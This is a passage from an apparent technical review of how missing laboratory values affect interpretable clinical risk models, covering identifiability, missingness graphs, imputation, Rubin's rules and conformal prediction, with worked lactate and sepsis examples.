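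Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR in the main analysis. This one case is encouraging, but undecided voters are not much like patients whom a doctor examined and chose not to test. Hospitals also rarely have anything like a vote that later reveals the missing answers.

*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) points out that this construction does not always yield a true MAR model when several combinations of values can be missing. The conclusion still holds, because some MAR explanation is nearly always available. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under mild conditions exactly one MAR explanation fits any given set of observed data. A good fit is therefore not evidence that values are MAR.

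An analyst can sometimes separate a patient's condition from the decision to test by assuming the data have a particular shape. If lactate levels in the whole population followed a bell curve, and the recorded levels looked like a bell curve with its left side cut off, an analyst could infer that doctors skipped patients with low levels. But lactate may not follow a bell curve, and Hennig (2021) notes in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* that the data can't show whether such an assumption holds.

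Morikawa and colleagues also show that an analysis can be right about the population and wrong about the patients in it. In a version of their example, half of 1,200 patients have high lactate:

- 400 patients have every result, and 200 of them have high lactate.
- 400 lack only lactate, and 300 of them have high lactate.
- 400 lack both sodium and lactate, and 100 of them have high lactate.

If lactate is unrelated to the other measurements, these records look exactly as if the laboratory had lost results at random. Imputation would give each untested patient a 50% chance of high lactate. That is correct on average, but the true chance is 75% in one group and 25% in the other.

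Data can sometimes show that a missingness assumption is false. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, consider a stricter version of MAR, in which missingness may depend only on variables recorded for every patient. If age is the only such variable, and lactate and creatinine are both sometimes missing, an analyst can test this version by comparing patients of the same age who have a recorded lactate. If those with higher lactate are more likely to have a creatinine result, the stricter version is false. If they aren't, it may still be false, because the test can't detect whether a patient's lactate level affects the chance of having lactate measured. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' test on shape functions can reject MCAR but never confirm it.

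### A hidden level and a result that never existed

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, ask whether any analysis of ordinary hospital records can separate patients' physiology from the care process. They begin by distinguishing different things that "missing" can mean. A patient has some level of lactate in the blood whether or not anyone measures it, so an untested patient's level exists but is hidden. A recorded lactate result, however, comes from a particular test, with a blood sample, an assay and a time. If no one ordered the test, the result is undefined. If the laboratory produced a result and then lost it, the result did exist.

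In Shahin and colleagues' illustration of a sentinel code, patients A and B have lactate results of 4.2 and 1.1, while C and D had no test and are both coded −1. The column is still called "lactate", but for C and D it records only the doctor's decision not to test. The column alone therefore shows who had a test.

Information theory can measure, in bits, how much a column reveals about whether a patient was tested. One bit is the amount needed to settle a fair coin flip. If doctors test 40% of patients, learning whether a given patient had the test provides 0.97 bits on average. A lactate column that marks missing results with a sentinel code contains all 0.97 bits, even if doctors choose whom to test at random.

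This prevents partial information decomposition from separating the result from the decision to test. The method divides the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts: what they share, what each adds alone, and what appears only when they are combined. Shahin and colleagues prove that, with a sentinel code, all the standard versions of the method assign no unique information to the decision. Suppose doctors order lactate when they suspect sepsis, and the decision to order it predicts death but the measured level adds nothing. The method would report that lactate and the decision share all the predictive information. A reader might conclude that the decision adds nothing to lactate, when all the predictive information actually comes from the decision.

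An analyst could avoid the missing-value code by keeping only tested patients, but then the decision to test is the same for everyone, so the data can't separate its effect from that of the patient's condition. If the analyst fills in the missing results instead, the answer depends on the rule used to fill them in.

### Why the information cannot be divided

The remaining option is to analyse the unmeasured lactate levels themselves, but we don't know how these were distributed among untested patients. Suppose 60 of the 600 untested patients died. Nearly all of those 60 may have had high lactate and nearly all the survivors normal lactate, in which case a test would have been very informative. It is also possible that lactate had nothing to do with who died. The records would be the same in both cases because they contain no lactate results for these patients.

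Let $L$ be the true lactate level, $Y$ the outcome, and $M$ the mask, equal to 1 if the patient had no test. The information that the level adds about the outcome, once we know whether the patient had a test, is $I(Y; L \mid M)$. Shahin and colleagues prove that the records restrict it only to a range. The lower end is

$$P(M=0)\, I(Y; L \mid M=0)$$

which comes entirely from tested patients. The upper end is higher by

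$$P(M=1)\, H(Y \mid M=1)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the outcome among untested patients, in bits. In the example, 60% of patients had no test and 10% of those died, so the range is 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.28 bits wide. As with the count of high lactates, the range does not shrink with more patients.

Shahin and colleagues also give a small example with a yes/no outcome and a yes/no level. Two ways of completing the same records agree on everything observed, but the level and the decision together provide 0.247 bits about the outcome in one and 0.556 bits in the other. An analyst who doesn't know this total can't divide it between the level and the decision. The proof allows the decision to depend on the level in any way. The problem would disappear if doctors' decisions depended only on the outcome and other recorded facts, but doctors usually order a lactate test because they suspect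 that lactate is high.

### Two hospitals and two opposite stories

Shahin and colleagues show that comparing hospitals can refute a set of assumptions that includes shared biology, but can't establish that biology is shared. The comparison is a natural approach to the problem because biology should be the same everywhere while testing habits differ, so a relationship that holds at every hospital might seem to be biological.

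In a hypothetical example, two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. Sepsis affects 300 patients at hospital A and 700 at hospital B. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the others. A model flags 90% of the patients with sepsis as high-risk and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

1. Hospital A has 340 flagged patients, 270 with sepsis and 70 without. Of these, 216 + 14 = 230 die, or 67.6%.
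2. Hospital B has 660 flagged patients, 630 with sepsis and 30 without. Of these, 504 + 6 = 510 die, or 77.3%.

The gap is 9.6 percentage points, although sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals. It arises because the flag is imperfect and a larger share of flagged patients at hospital B have sepsis. Among unflagged patients, the death rates are 22.7% and 32.4%, about the same gap.

An opposite story fits the same records. Suppose the flag is always right and patients with the same condition fare worse at hospital B.

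| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis at A and B | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% |
| Accuracy of the flag | Wrong for 10% | Always right |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis at A and B | 80% and 80% | 67.6% and 77.3% |
| Deaths among other patients at A and B | 20% and 20% | 22.7% and 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from A to B | None | Risk rises by 9.6 points |

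About 340 flagged patients per hospital would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. But even an unlimited number of patients would not show which explanation is true, because both predict the same number of deaths and survivors in every group.

Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove shared biology either. Suppose half the flagged patients at each hospital have some unrecorded trait. At one hospital, 60% of patients with the trait die and 40% of those without it. At the other, the rates are reversed. Both hospitals have a 50% death rate among flagged patients, even though the trait has opposite effects at each.

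Shahin and colleagues accept that such exact cancellation would be unusual, so agreement across many different hospitals is still some evidence for a shared mechanism. The "different care" explanation also requires a flag that is never wrong, which a doctor would reject at once. But the doctor would be relying on knowledge about the flag, which supports the paper's main point that the death rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real comparisons between hospitals mislead people.

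### What a curve or a rule can still tell a doctor

Shahin and colleagues rule out separating the doctor's decision from the patient's condition, and a GAM with a sentinel code does not do so, even though it scores "not measured" separately from measured lactate. The measured part of the curve comes only from patients whom doctors chose to test. A tested patient with normal lactate probably looked ill for some other reason, so normal results may seem more dangerous than they would if everyone had the test. The difference between the score for "not measured" and the score for a normal result therefore reflects both the patient's condition and the doctor's decision.

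A decision tree can make the mixture harder to see. If the tree splits patients by whether lactate is above 4 and untested patients have the code −1, they go down the "no" branch along with patients whose measured lactate was normal. The rule appears to describe blood chemistry, but for most patients in that branch it may reflect only that nobody ordered the test.

A model can predict risk from the recorded values and the mask without separating the patient's condition from the decision to test. Shahin and colleagues agree that missingness indicators are often among the best predictors. At hospital A, a flagged patient has a 67.6% risk of death under either explanation, so a doctor deciding whom to check on tonight can use that figure without knowing which explanation is correct.

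The two explanations require different actions. If "different care" is right, hospital B should find out why its patients fare worse, but if "different patients" is right, it has nothing to fix. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between social groups, where people may mistake the results of unequal care for a biological difference, or the reverse.

### Diagrams of why values are missing

Analysts have to get the missing knowledge from outside the records. They can state it in a missingness graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each incomplete variable has its own node for whether it is missing. Mohan and Pearl's example is a school survey of students' weight. If students lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow leads to the node for missing weight. If teenagers of certain ages refuse to answer, an arrow runs from age to that node. If obese students are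 embarrassed to answer, an arrow runs from obesity to its own missingness, which *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) calls self-masking.

Given a graph, an analyst can work out which quantities can be recovered from the data. In the embarrassed students' case, no algorithm can recover the joint distribution of age, gender and obesity, however large the sample. But self-masking does not always prevent recovery. For example, recovery may be possible when doctors' decisions to test depend on the patient's lactate level and everyone has a yes/no reading for low blood pressure.

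1. Among tested patients, 60% of those with high lactate have low blood pressure, compared with 10% of those with normal lactate.
2. Among all 1,000 patients, 20% have low blood pressure.
3. If a share $q$ of all patients has high lactate, then $0.6q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.2$, so $q$ is 20%.

The calculation recovers the share without testing anyone else. It assumes that, among patients with the same lactate level, blood pressure has no influence on who gets a test. In an emergency department the reverse is closer to the truth, because doctors can see the blood pressure when they order the test but can't yet see the lactate. The method would suit a sign that doctors learn about only after deciding whether to test.

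The data can't confirm most arrows in a causal graph. Mohan and Pearl give two graphs that are statistically indistinguishable but require different calculations, so no algorithm can choose the right one from the data alone. A graph is still useful because a doctor can object to a particular arrow, which is much easier than judging whether an abstract independence condition holds.

Graphs can also show which variables to leave out of an imputation model, contrary to the common advice to include every available one. Mathur and colleagues show that including a variable can break the MAR assumption even if it has no missing values. When they studied changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, their analysis indicated that income should be left out, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero. They recommend including fully recorded variables that affect either the values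 of interest or whether those values are missing.

### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who can't defend a single assumption can report how the answer changes under several. If high lactate is half as common among untested patients as among tested ones, the share among all 1,000 is 21%, halfway between the two analysts' estimates of 12% and 30%. A model builder could do the same with a shape function by imputing lactate under MAR, then lowering the imputed values by various amounts and retraining the model each time. If lowering the values slightly makes a bend in the curve disappear, that bend deserves little trust.

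Shahin and colleagues calculate the largest gap in death rates for the two hospitals that differences between patients alone could produce, given how often the flag is wrong.

| Flag's error rate | Largest gap with no difference in care |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 16.0 points |

The observed gap of 9.6 points requires an error rate of at least about 6.3%. When the death rates of flagged and unflagged patients are considered together, only an error rate of exactly 10% fits. If a separate study compared the flag with careful diagnoses and found an error rate of 2%, the hospitals' care or their patients' biology would have to differ. This conclusion assumes that sepsis is a yes/no condition and that the flag makes both kinds of error equally often at both hospitals.

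### Collecting data that doctors' suspicions did not select

Testing every patient removes the selection, but it isn't enough on its own to compare hospitals. If both hospitals gave everyone a perfect test for sepsis, the results would show that 30% of patients at A and 70% at B have it, and that it is equally deadly at both. With an imperfect test, patients with the same result could still be more likely to have sepsis at one hospital than at the other. Shahin and colleagues therefore require the test to capture everything about the patient's physiology that affects the outcome and to work the same way everywhere, a standard few laboratory tests come close to meeting.

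Two imperfect tests can be enough if their errors are independent. Suppose both hospitals give every patient two yes/no tests for sepsis. The combinations of results provide six independent proportions, three per hospital, and there are six unknowns: how common sepsis is at each hospital, and two error rates for each test. Shahin and colleagues prove that the analyst can solve for all six if sepsis is more common at one hospital and each test has the same error rates at both. The analyst can then use patients' outcomes to calculate how deadly sepsis is at each hospital.

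The difference in patients that caused the ambiguity now helps to resolve it. But the tests' errors may not be independent. Two tests on the same contaminated blood sample would both be wrong, and severe sepsis may trigger both tests while mild sepsis triggers neither. Shahin and colleagues point out that these assumptions are at least about tests, which laboratory scientists can investigate.

Hospitals can also change who gets a test. Mohan and Pearl mention a survey method in which researchers follow up a random sample of people who did not respond. In the lactate example, the hospital could test a random 60 of the 600 patients whom doctors would have left untested. If 6 had high lactate, the best estimate for all 1,000 patients would be 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 24%. The 60 extra tests would narrow the range from 60 percentage points to about 10, which more ordinary records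 could not do.

Random testing costs money and takes blood from patients who probably don't need the test. A hospital about to adopt a new testing rule can learn something similar by introducing it ward by ward, in random order. In both cases, a high result may lead a doctor to start treatment that changes the outcome. Random testing would still show how common high lactate is, but the death rates would reflect the effects of testing as well as the patients' condition.

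## How uncertain a prediction and its explanation are when values are missing

Suppose a model gives a patient log-odds of death of −3, plus 1.5 if her lactate is high. Her risk is 4.7% if her lactate is normal and 18.2% if it is high, but nobody has measured it. If the chance that it is high is $q$, her risk is

$$(1-q) \times 4.7\% + q \times 18.2\%$$

In the earlier example, 30% of the tested patients had high lactate. If values are missing at random (MAR), her chance of high lactate, $q$, is also 30%, and her risk is 8.8%. If doctors skip the test mainly in patients who look well, $q$ might be 5%, which makes her risk 5.4%. A hospital that starts treatment at a risk of 8% would treat her in the first case but not in the second. The decision changes when $q$ is about 24%, and we cannot tell from ordinary records whether her $q$ is above or below that.

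Filling in an average value can understate a patient's risk. With her lactate set to the average of 0.3, on a scale where normal is 0 and high is 1, her predicted risk is 7.2% instead of 8.8%, low enough that she would go untreated.

### Four sources of uncertainty

One source of uncertainty is chance in the outcome. Even if her lactate were known to be high, nobody could tell whether she would be among the 18% who die.

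Another source of uncertainty is error in the fitted model, since the weight of 1.5 for high lactate is estimated from a limited number of patients. If its standard error is 0.3, its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 2.1. With a 30% chance of high lactate, her risk could be from 6.6% to 12.0% across that interval.

The lactate value itself is also unknown, so her risk is either 4.7% or 18.2%. Finally, the missingness mechanism is uncertain, and it determines whether her chance of high lactate is 30% or 5%.

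More training data of the same kind would reduce only the error in the fitted model. A lactate test would provide the missing value, so her doctor would no longer need to guess why it was missing. The table shows which sources of uncertainty common methods take into account. Conformal prediction, explained below, bases its answers on the size of the model's errors for earlier patients.

| Method | Chance in the outcome | Error in the fitted model | Unknown value | Doubt about the mechanism |
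|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk after single imputation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confidence interval after single imputation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Multiple imputation | No | Yes | Yes, if the imputation model is right | No |
| Sensitivity analysis | No | No | No | Yes, for the mechanisms tried |
| Conformal prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | On average, while testing habits stay the same |

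### Showing a range, declining to predict or ordering the test

The software could show the doctor that the risk is 5.4% to 8.8%, depending on why lactate is missing, and that it will be 4.7% or 18.2% once the result arrives. A clinician in the survey by Stempfle and colleagues asked for something similar, writing that if software imputes a value, "it should be clearly indicated, ideally with the associated uncertainty", so that doctors can compare predictions with and without it. These figures also show when the missing value wouldn't change the treatment decision. If treatment started at 20%, this patient would go untreated whatever her lactate was.

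The model could also decline to predict. Researchers have studied this option since the 1970s, according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), which distinguishes between abstaining because a mistake is likely and abstaining because the case is very different from the training data. Either reason can apply to a patient with missing values, because a missing result may be decisive for the prediction or her combination of missing values may not appear in the training data.

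A predicted risk alone doesn't tell a doctor why a case is uncertain. Another patient might have a complete record and a risk of 8.8%, and a lactate test wouldn't help with that decision. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) distinguishes between missing information and hard cases in dementia. The doctor should get the missing test in the first situation and ask a specialist in the second. The method raises a patient's uncertainty score according to how much important information is missing, and withholds the prediction if the score is above a fixed limit. But an input that is important on average may be irrelevant to a particular decision. Lactate matters for the first patient because the 8% threshold lies between her two possible risks.

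Declining to predict in uncertain cases can also reduce a model's performance. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) tested models that refer such cases to a doctor, using several kinds of intensive-care data. The models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about wrong ones, particularly for rarer conditions. Keeping only the confident predictions could therefore lower performance substantially, even in models that scored well on standard measures.

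Medical language models seldom decline to answer when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers removed information from cases, and human raters thought the model should decline to answer in 78% of them, and in over 90% of those where the missing information was moderately or highly important. The model declined in only 13% of the cases where the raters thought it should.

For the patient without a lactate result, the obvious answer is to order the test. How much the test is worth also depends on the mechanism. Starting treatment at 8% implies that failing to treat one patient who would otherwise die is as bad as treating 11.5 patients who would have survived anyway, because 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5. Take 100 patients like her:

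- If 30 have high lactate, the hospital would treat all 100 without a test. Testing everyone and treating only those 30 is worth as much as avoiding about 29 needless treatments.
- If 5 have high lactate, the hospital would treat nobody without a test. Testing everyone and treating those 5 is worth as much as avoiding about 6 needless treatments.

The test is over four times as valuable if 30 of the patients have high lactate. The hospital has to weigh that value against the test's price and, as *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) notes, any danger or discomfort it causes.

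Computer scientists call the problem of choosing what to measure next active feature acquisition. A model uses a patient's known values to choose the next measurement by comparing its expected benefit with its cost. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) trains such a model on past records with missing values, but assumes that the values are missing at random (MAR) and that the records contain enough different combinations of tests. If doctors skipped lactate tests in patients who looked well, the model would overestimate how often the test would come back high in such patients.

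These policies are hard to test on past records for the same reason. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares policies that each order one more laboratory panel for intensive-care patients. If a patient's doctor never ordered that panel, the record doesn't show what the results would have been.

### Rubin's rules

Rubin's rules combine the results of multiple imputation. Suppose an analyst makes $m$ completed datasets, fits the model to each and gets estimates $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$ of some quantity, such as the weight of lactate. The pooled estimate $\bar{Q}$ is their average, and its variance is

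$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Here $W$ is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate fits, which measures the error each fit would have if its filled-in values were real. $B$ is the variance of the estimates between datasets, $\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_i (Q_i - \bar{Q})^2$, which measures how much the estimate changes with the filled-in values. The extra $1/m$ allows for the limited number of imputations.

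For example, five datasets might give lactate weights of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8, each with a standard error of 0.3. Their average is 1.5, $W$ is 0.09 and $B$ is 0.05, so $T$ is 0.09 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.15. The pooled standard error is the square root of $T$, or about 0.39. An analyst who filled in the values only once would report a standard error of 0.3 and, for a weight of 1.5, a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 2.1. The pooled interval is wider, about 0.7 to 2.3.

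These rules measure disagreement between draws from one imputation model, so they can't detect an error that all the draws share. If the model puts the patient's chance of high lactate at 30%, about 30 of every 100 draws will be high and the average risk will be close to 8.8%. Using a thousand draws would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward 5.4%. A sensitivity analysis is still needed when the missingness mechanism is in doubt.

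### Confidence intervals for explanations

Imputation also makes explanations uncertain, including curves and rankings of inputs. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested whether confidence intervals around explanations reflect this. They examined three kinds:

- Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when someone shuffles one input between patients.
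- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. For a GAM, this is the shape function shifted up or down.
- Shapley importance is the average size of an input's Shapley values.

They simulated datasets of 1,000 cases from two formulas. In the linear formula, the outcome was $X_1 - X_2$ plus random noise. The nonlinear formula included a square root, a squared term and a product of two inputs. They deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of values under MCAR, MAR or MNAR, then filled the gaps in four ways. Two methods imputed each missing value once, using either the mean or a random-forest method called MissForest. The other two were versions of chained equations with 10, 20 or 40 imputations, using more when more data were missing.

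For each completed dataset, they drew as many as 20 resamples, fitted a linear model or boosted trees to each, and calculated the explanations. They used Rubin's rules to combine the results from multiple imputation. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval contained the explanation that complete data would give on average.

Single imputation made the intervals too narrow, and in most cases only multiple imputation came close to 95% coverage. Mean imputation did especially badly for permutation and Shapley importance. With boosted trees, its intervals for permutation importance became narrower as more data went missing, because replacing values with the mean reduces variation. Mean imputation also made important inputs look less important, whereas MissForest made them look more important, perhaps because it used the outcome to fill in their values.

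Multiple imputation did well partly by luck, because chained equations overestimated the variance and resampling underestimated it, and the two errors often cancelled out. Its intervals were sometimes better than those from complete data. Golchian and Wright warn that the errors may not cancel out elsewhere. With the linear model, every method gave considerably worse intervals for partial dependence when missingness depended on the missing value itself.

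They then deleted 40% of the values at random from a dataset of 1,599 red wines and predicted the wines' quality. The mean squared error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.42 with multiple imputation and 0.48 with mean imputation. Alcohol was the most important input, but mean imputation drastically understated its importance and gave narrower intervals than complete data did. The partial dependence curve was about right between 9% and 12% alcohol but wrong at the extremes, where fewer values remained. Doctors often most need a medical model's curve to be right at the extremes.

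### Shapley values and rankings of inputs

Mean imputation has a peculiar effect on individual explanations. In a linear model, the Shapley value of an input is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the input's average. If the software fills in the average, the Shapley value is exactly zero, as *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* points out. The explanation for the patient without a lactate result would therefore give lactate no credit or blame, even though her result could nearly quadruple her risk. A doctor might conclude that lactate doesn't matter for her, when it is the most important thing to find out.

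The paper also compared imputation methods on 20,640 California housing records. With 20% of values missing, MissForest gave the most accurate predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.174. A method based on the normal distribution had a larger prediction error, 0.239, but its Shapley values were closer to those from complete data, with an error of 0.054 compared with 0.061 for MissForest.

The same paper warns that using boosted trees to handle missing values without imputation can seriously distort explanations. The error in their Shapley values was about 0.35, but the comparison isn't fair because the reference values came from a linear regression, and Shapley values for boosted trees would differ from those even with complete data. The error stayed between 0.345 and 0.362 whether 20% or 80% of values were missing, which suggests that the choice of model caused most of it.

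Another test of an explanation is whether it changes when data go missing. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, using data from 568 patients who had blood in their urine, some of whom had bladder cancer. They deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of values at random and compared the ten most important inputs before and after. With their own readable method, CACTUS, nine of the original ten inputs remained in the top ten after 30% of values were deleted. With LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, six remained.

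Doctors would reasonably prefer the more stable ranking, but stability doesn't show that a ranking is medically right. A model that always relies on which patients had a test would also give a stable ranking. Values in this experiment were missing completely at random, so the experiment shows little about what happens when doctors choose whom to test.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For a yes/no outcome such as death, it works as follows:

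1. Train a model on one group of patients.
2. Apply it to a separate calibration group whose outcomes are known. Give each patient a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If a patient with a 20% predicted risk dies, the score is 0.8. If the patient survives, it is 0.2.
3. Find a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score for each possible outcome and keep the outcomes at or below the threshold.

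The answer can be "survives", "dies", both or neither. When the outcome is a number, such as length of stay, the method gives an interval. The answer or interval includes the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average if the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration group.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, prove that this guarantee still holds after imputation. It holds for almost any imputation method that treats all patients alike and for every missingness mechanism, so nobody has to know why values are missing.

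But the guarantee holds only on average. If 800 of 1,000 patients have a lactate result, and the sets are right for 94% of those patients but only 74% of the 200 without a result, coverage still averages 90%. The error rate is more than four times as high for patients without a result as for those with one.

Zaffran and colleagues explain why this happens. Suppose an outcome is a linear function of normally distributed inputs, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If one input with weight $\beta$ is missing, the shortest interval with 90% coverage has width

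$$2 \times 1.645 \times \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \beta^2 v}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the missing input that the recorded values leave unexplained. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $v = 1$, the width is 7.4. It is 3.3 if the input is present. An interval that stays about the same width for everyone will be too wide for patients with the test and too narrow for patients without it.

Coverage can be much lower for some combinations of missing values than it is on average. In a simulation with ten inputs, Fan, Park and colleagues (*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, 2025) imputed the missing values and then used ordinary conformal prediction. Average coverage was 90.6%, but coverage for the worst combination of missing values was 61.8%.

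### Coverage for each mask

Zaffran and colleagues make the calibration records resemble the new patient's. If she has no lactate result, their method hides lactate in the calibration records too before calculating the scores. One version uses only calibration patients who have every value she has. Another uses all of them, so it needs less data but tends to give wider intervals.

Both versions were tested on 28,855 trauma patients to predict platelet levels on arrival at hospital, which are hard to measure in time. For combinations of missing values shared by more than 200 patients, both versions brought coverage closer to 90% than the ordinary method did. The ordinary method covered some groups too rarely, including patients with no missing values.

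The proof requires values to be missing completely at random, and the lactate example shows why. A tested patient whose lactate is hidden still differs from one whose doctor saw no need for a test. If 30% of tested patients and 5% of untested ones have high lactate, the calibration group is sicker than the untested patients it represents. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) needs the same assumption for its proof, although its intervals also worked in simulations with other missingness mechanisms.

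Fan, Park and colleagues remove that assumption by weighting the calibration patients. They impute the calibration data, hide the values the new patient lacks, and give more weight to patients whose recorded values and outcomes resemble those of people who really have her pattern of missing values. This can work even under MNAR because the guarantee concerns the outcome, which the hospital eventually observes, not the lactate level, which it never observes.

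But the weights have to be estimated, and they seem to help little in practice. Without them, coverage for the worst mask was still about 89% in a simulation, so most of the improvement over 61.8% appears to come from hiding the same values. In a simulation with 100 inputs, two versions of the weighted method reached about 91% and 88% coverage.

Rare masks are a problem for any method. To guarantee 90% coverage for a mask without further assumptions, conformal prediction needs at least nine calibration patients with that mask. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every possible outcome, which makes it correct but useless. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) shows more generally that guarantees for every mask are often uninformative without some assumption about the data.

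The method in *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) sets each patient's threshold without imputation, using the outputs of many decision trees and the mask, which records which inputs are missing. It guarantees coverage among all patients who lack a given input, such as lactate, under any missingness mechanism. Another version guarantees coverage for each mask that occurs in the calibration data. For any other mask, the guarantee is only approximate and depends on how well the trees and the mask represent patients with that mask.

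The researchers tested the method on length of stay in intensive care, with 1,000 calibration patients and 2,331 test patients who had 50 different masks. Coverage fell short of 90% by an average of less than half a percentage point per mask. The masks with coverage below 85% were rare in the calibration data. When they replaced the trees with imputation by chained equations, the intervals were about as long, but the average shortfall was 4.9 points and 27 of the 50 masks had coverage below 90%.

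### What happens across hospitals

A simpler method is to calibrate separately for patients with and without a particular test. Doctors can easily understand these groups, which stay the same when the model is updated. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 106,488 records from 82 US hospitals in the eICU database, and on 58,879 patients from six care units of one hospital in MIMIC-IV. The models used data from the first day in intensive care to predict death in hospital.

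The researchers used a separate set of patients to choose the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals or units. They then compared three ways to set the threshold: a single threshold for all patients, separate thresholds for patients with and without the measurement, and separate thresholds for each third of predicted risk. The table shows the worst-group coverage gap, which is how many percentage points coverage was from 90% in either the patients with the measurement or those without it, whichever was further off.

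| Data | Model | One threshold | By missingness | By predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| eICU | Boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| eICU | Neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | Boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | Neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Calibrating separately by missingness reduced the gap in all six rows, by a median of 1.9 points. But calibrating by predicted risk did better in five of them, even though the gap was measured on the missingness groups. It also did better in all six when You et al. checked the groups defined by dozens of other measurements. For boosted trees in eICU, the worst gap among those groups was 2.0 points when calibrating by risk and 11.6 when calibrating by missingness.

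This suggests that the model's errors depend more on how ill patients are than on whether they had one particular test. But grouping by risk doesn't guarantee coverage for patients without a test, and updating the model that defines the groups can move patients between them.

The improvement was also smaller within individual hospitals. On average across 76 eICU hospitals, calibrating separately by missingness reduced the gap by 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network, but increased it by 0.23 for boosted trees, though that increase could be due to chance.

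For logistic regression and the neural network, the main reason was that errors at different hospitals cancelled out. If coverage for patients without a test is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the combined figure matches the 90% target, although each hospital misses it by 5 points. For boosted trees, the change came from pooling all the patients, which gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common, and the method's errors happened to look smaller there. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good combined result applies to its own patients.

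Overall coverage can also be close to 90% when the method fails for most patients who die. Fewer than 11% of the eICU patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be right about 89% of the time. With boosted trees and separate calibration by missingness, overall coverage was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had "dies" in their prediction set. Calibrating by both risk and outcome raised that share to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then had both "survives" and "dies" in their set and so got no definite prediction.

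Even a correct set may not be enough for the doctor to decide whether to treat. With a threshold of 0.5, the patient without a lactate result would be labelled "survives" whether her risk was 5.4% or 8.8%, but the hospital would treat her at only one of those risks.

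## Whether a model must state why values are missing

Suppose a readable model lowers a patient's predicted risk because she has no lactate result. Her doctor can see the weight for the missing result, but not whether earlier patients went untested because they looked well or because the laboratory was closed. Whether the developer must supply that information depends partly on how the doctor will use the model.

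### The argument for an explicit account

The argument that an interpretable clinical model needs an explicit account of its missing data runs as follows:

1. Doctors act on the reasons a model gives, as well as on the predicted risk.
2. Those reasons depend on why values were missing and what the developer did about it.
3. Readers can't see either of these in the finished curves, weights or rules.
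4. Someone who has only the finished model therefore can't fully interpret it.

A doctor who sees that low blood pressure raised a patient's predicted risk may treat the blood pressure. But if the software only flags high-risk patients for a nurse to check on, nobody uses the model's reasons, and a well-calibrated risk estimate is enough.

Interpretable models are known to depend on missing data. In the pneumonia model, a normal heart rate added 0.22 to the score only because staff had left normal heart rates out of the record. An M-GAM displays its terms for missing values, but the weight for a missing test doesn't show why doctors skipped the test.

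Every interpretable model should come with its rule for handling missing values, but the case for also explaining why they are missing is weaker. If the software fills in $X_3$ as $X_1 + 2X_2$ and the hospital doesn't publish that rule, nobody can inspect the whole calculation, so the model isn't interpretable in the usual sense. But a person could work out every prediction by hand without knowing why a value was missing. Readers need the reason only when they draw a conclusion about the patient from the model's weights or decide whether to order the test, so the explanation matters mainly for models used in those ways.

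### Why prediction may not need the reason

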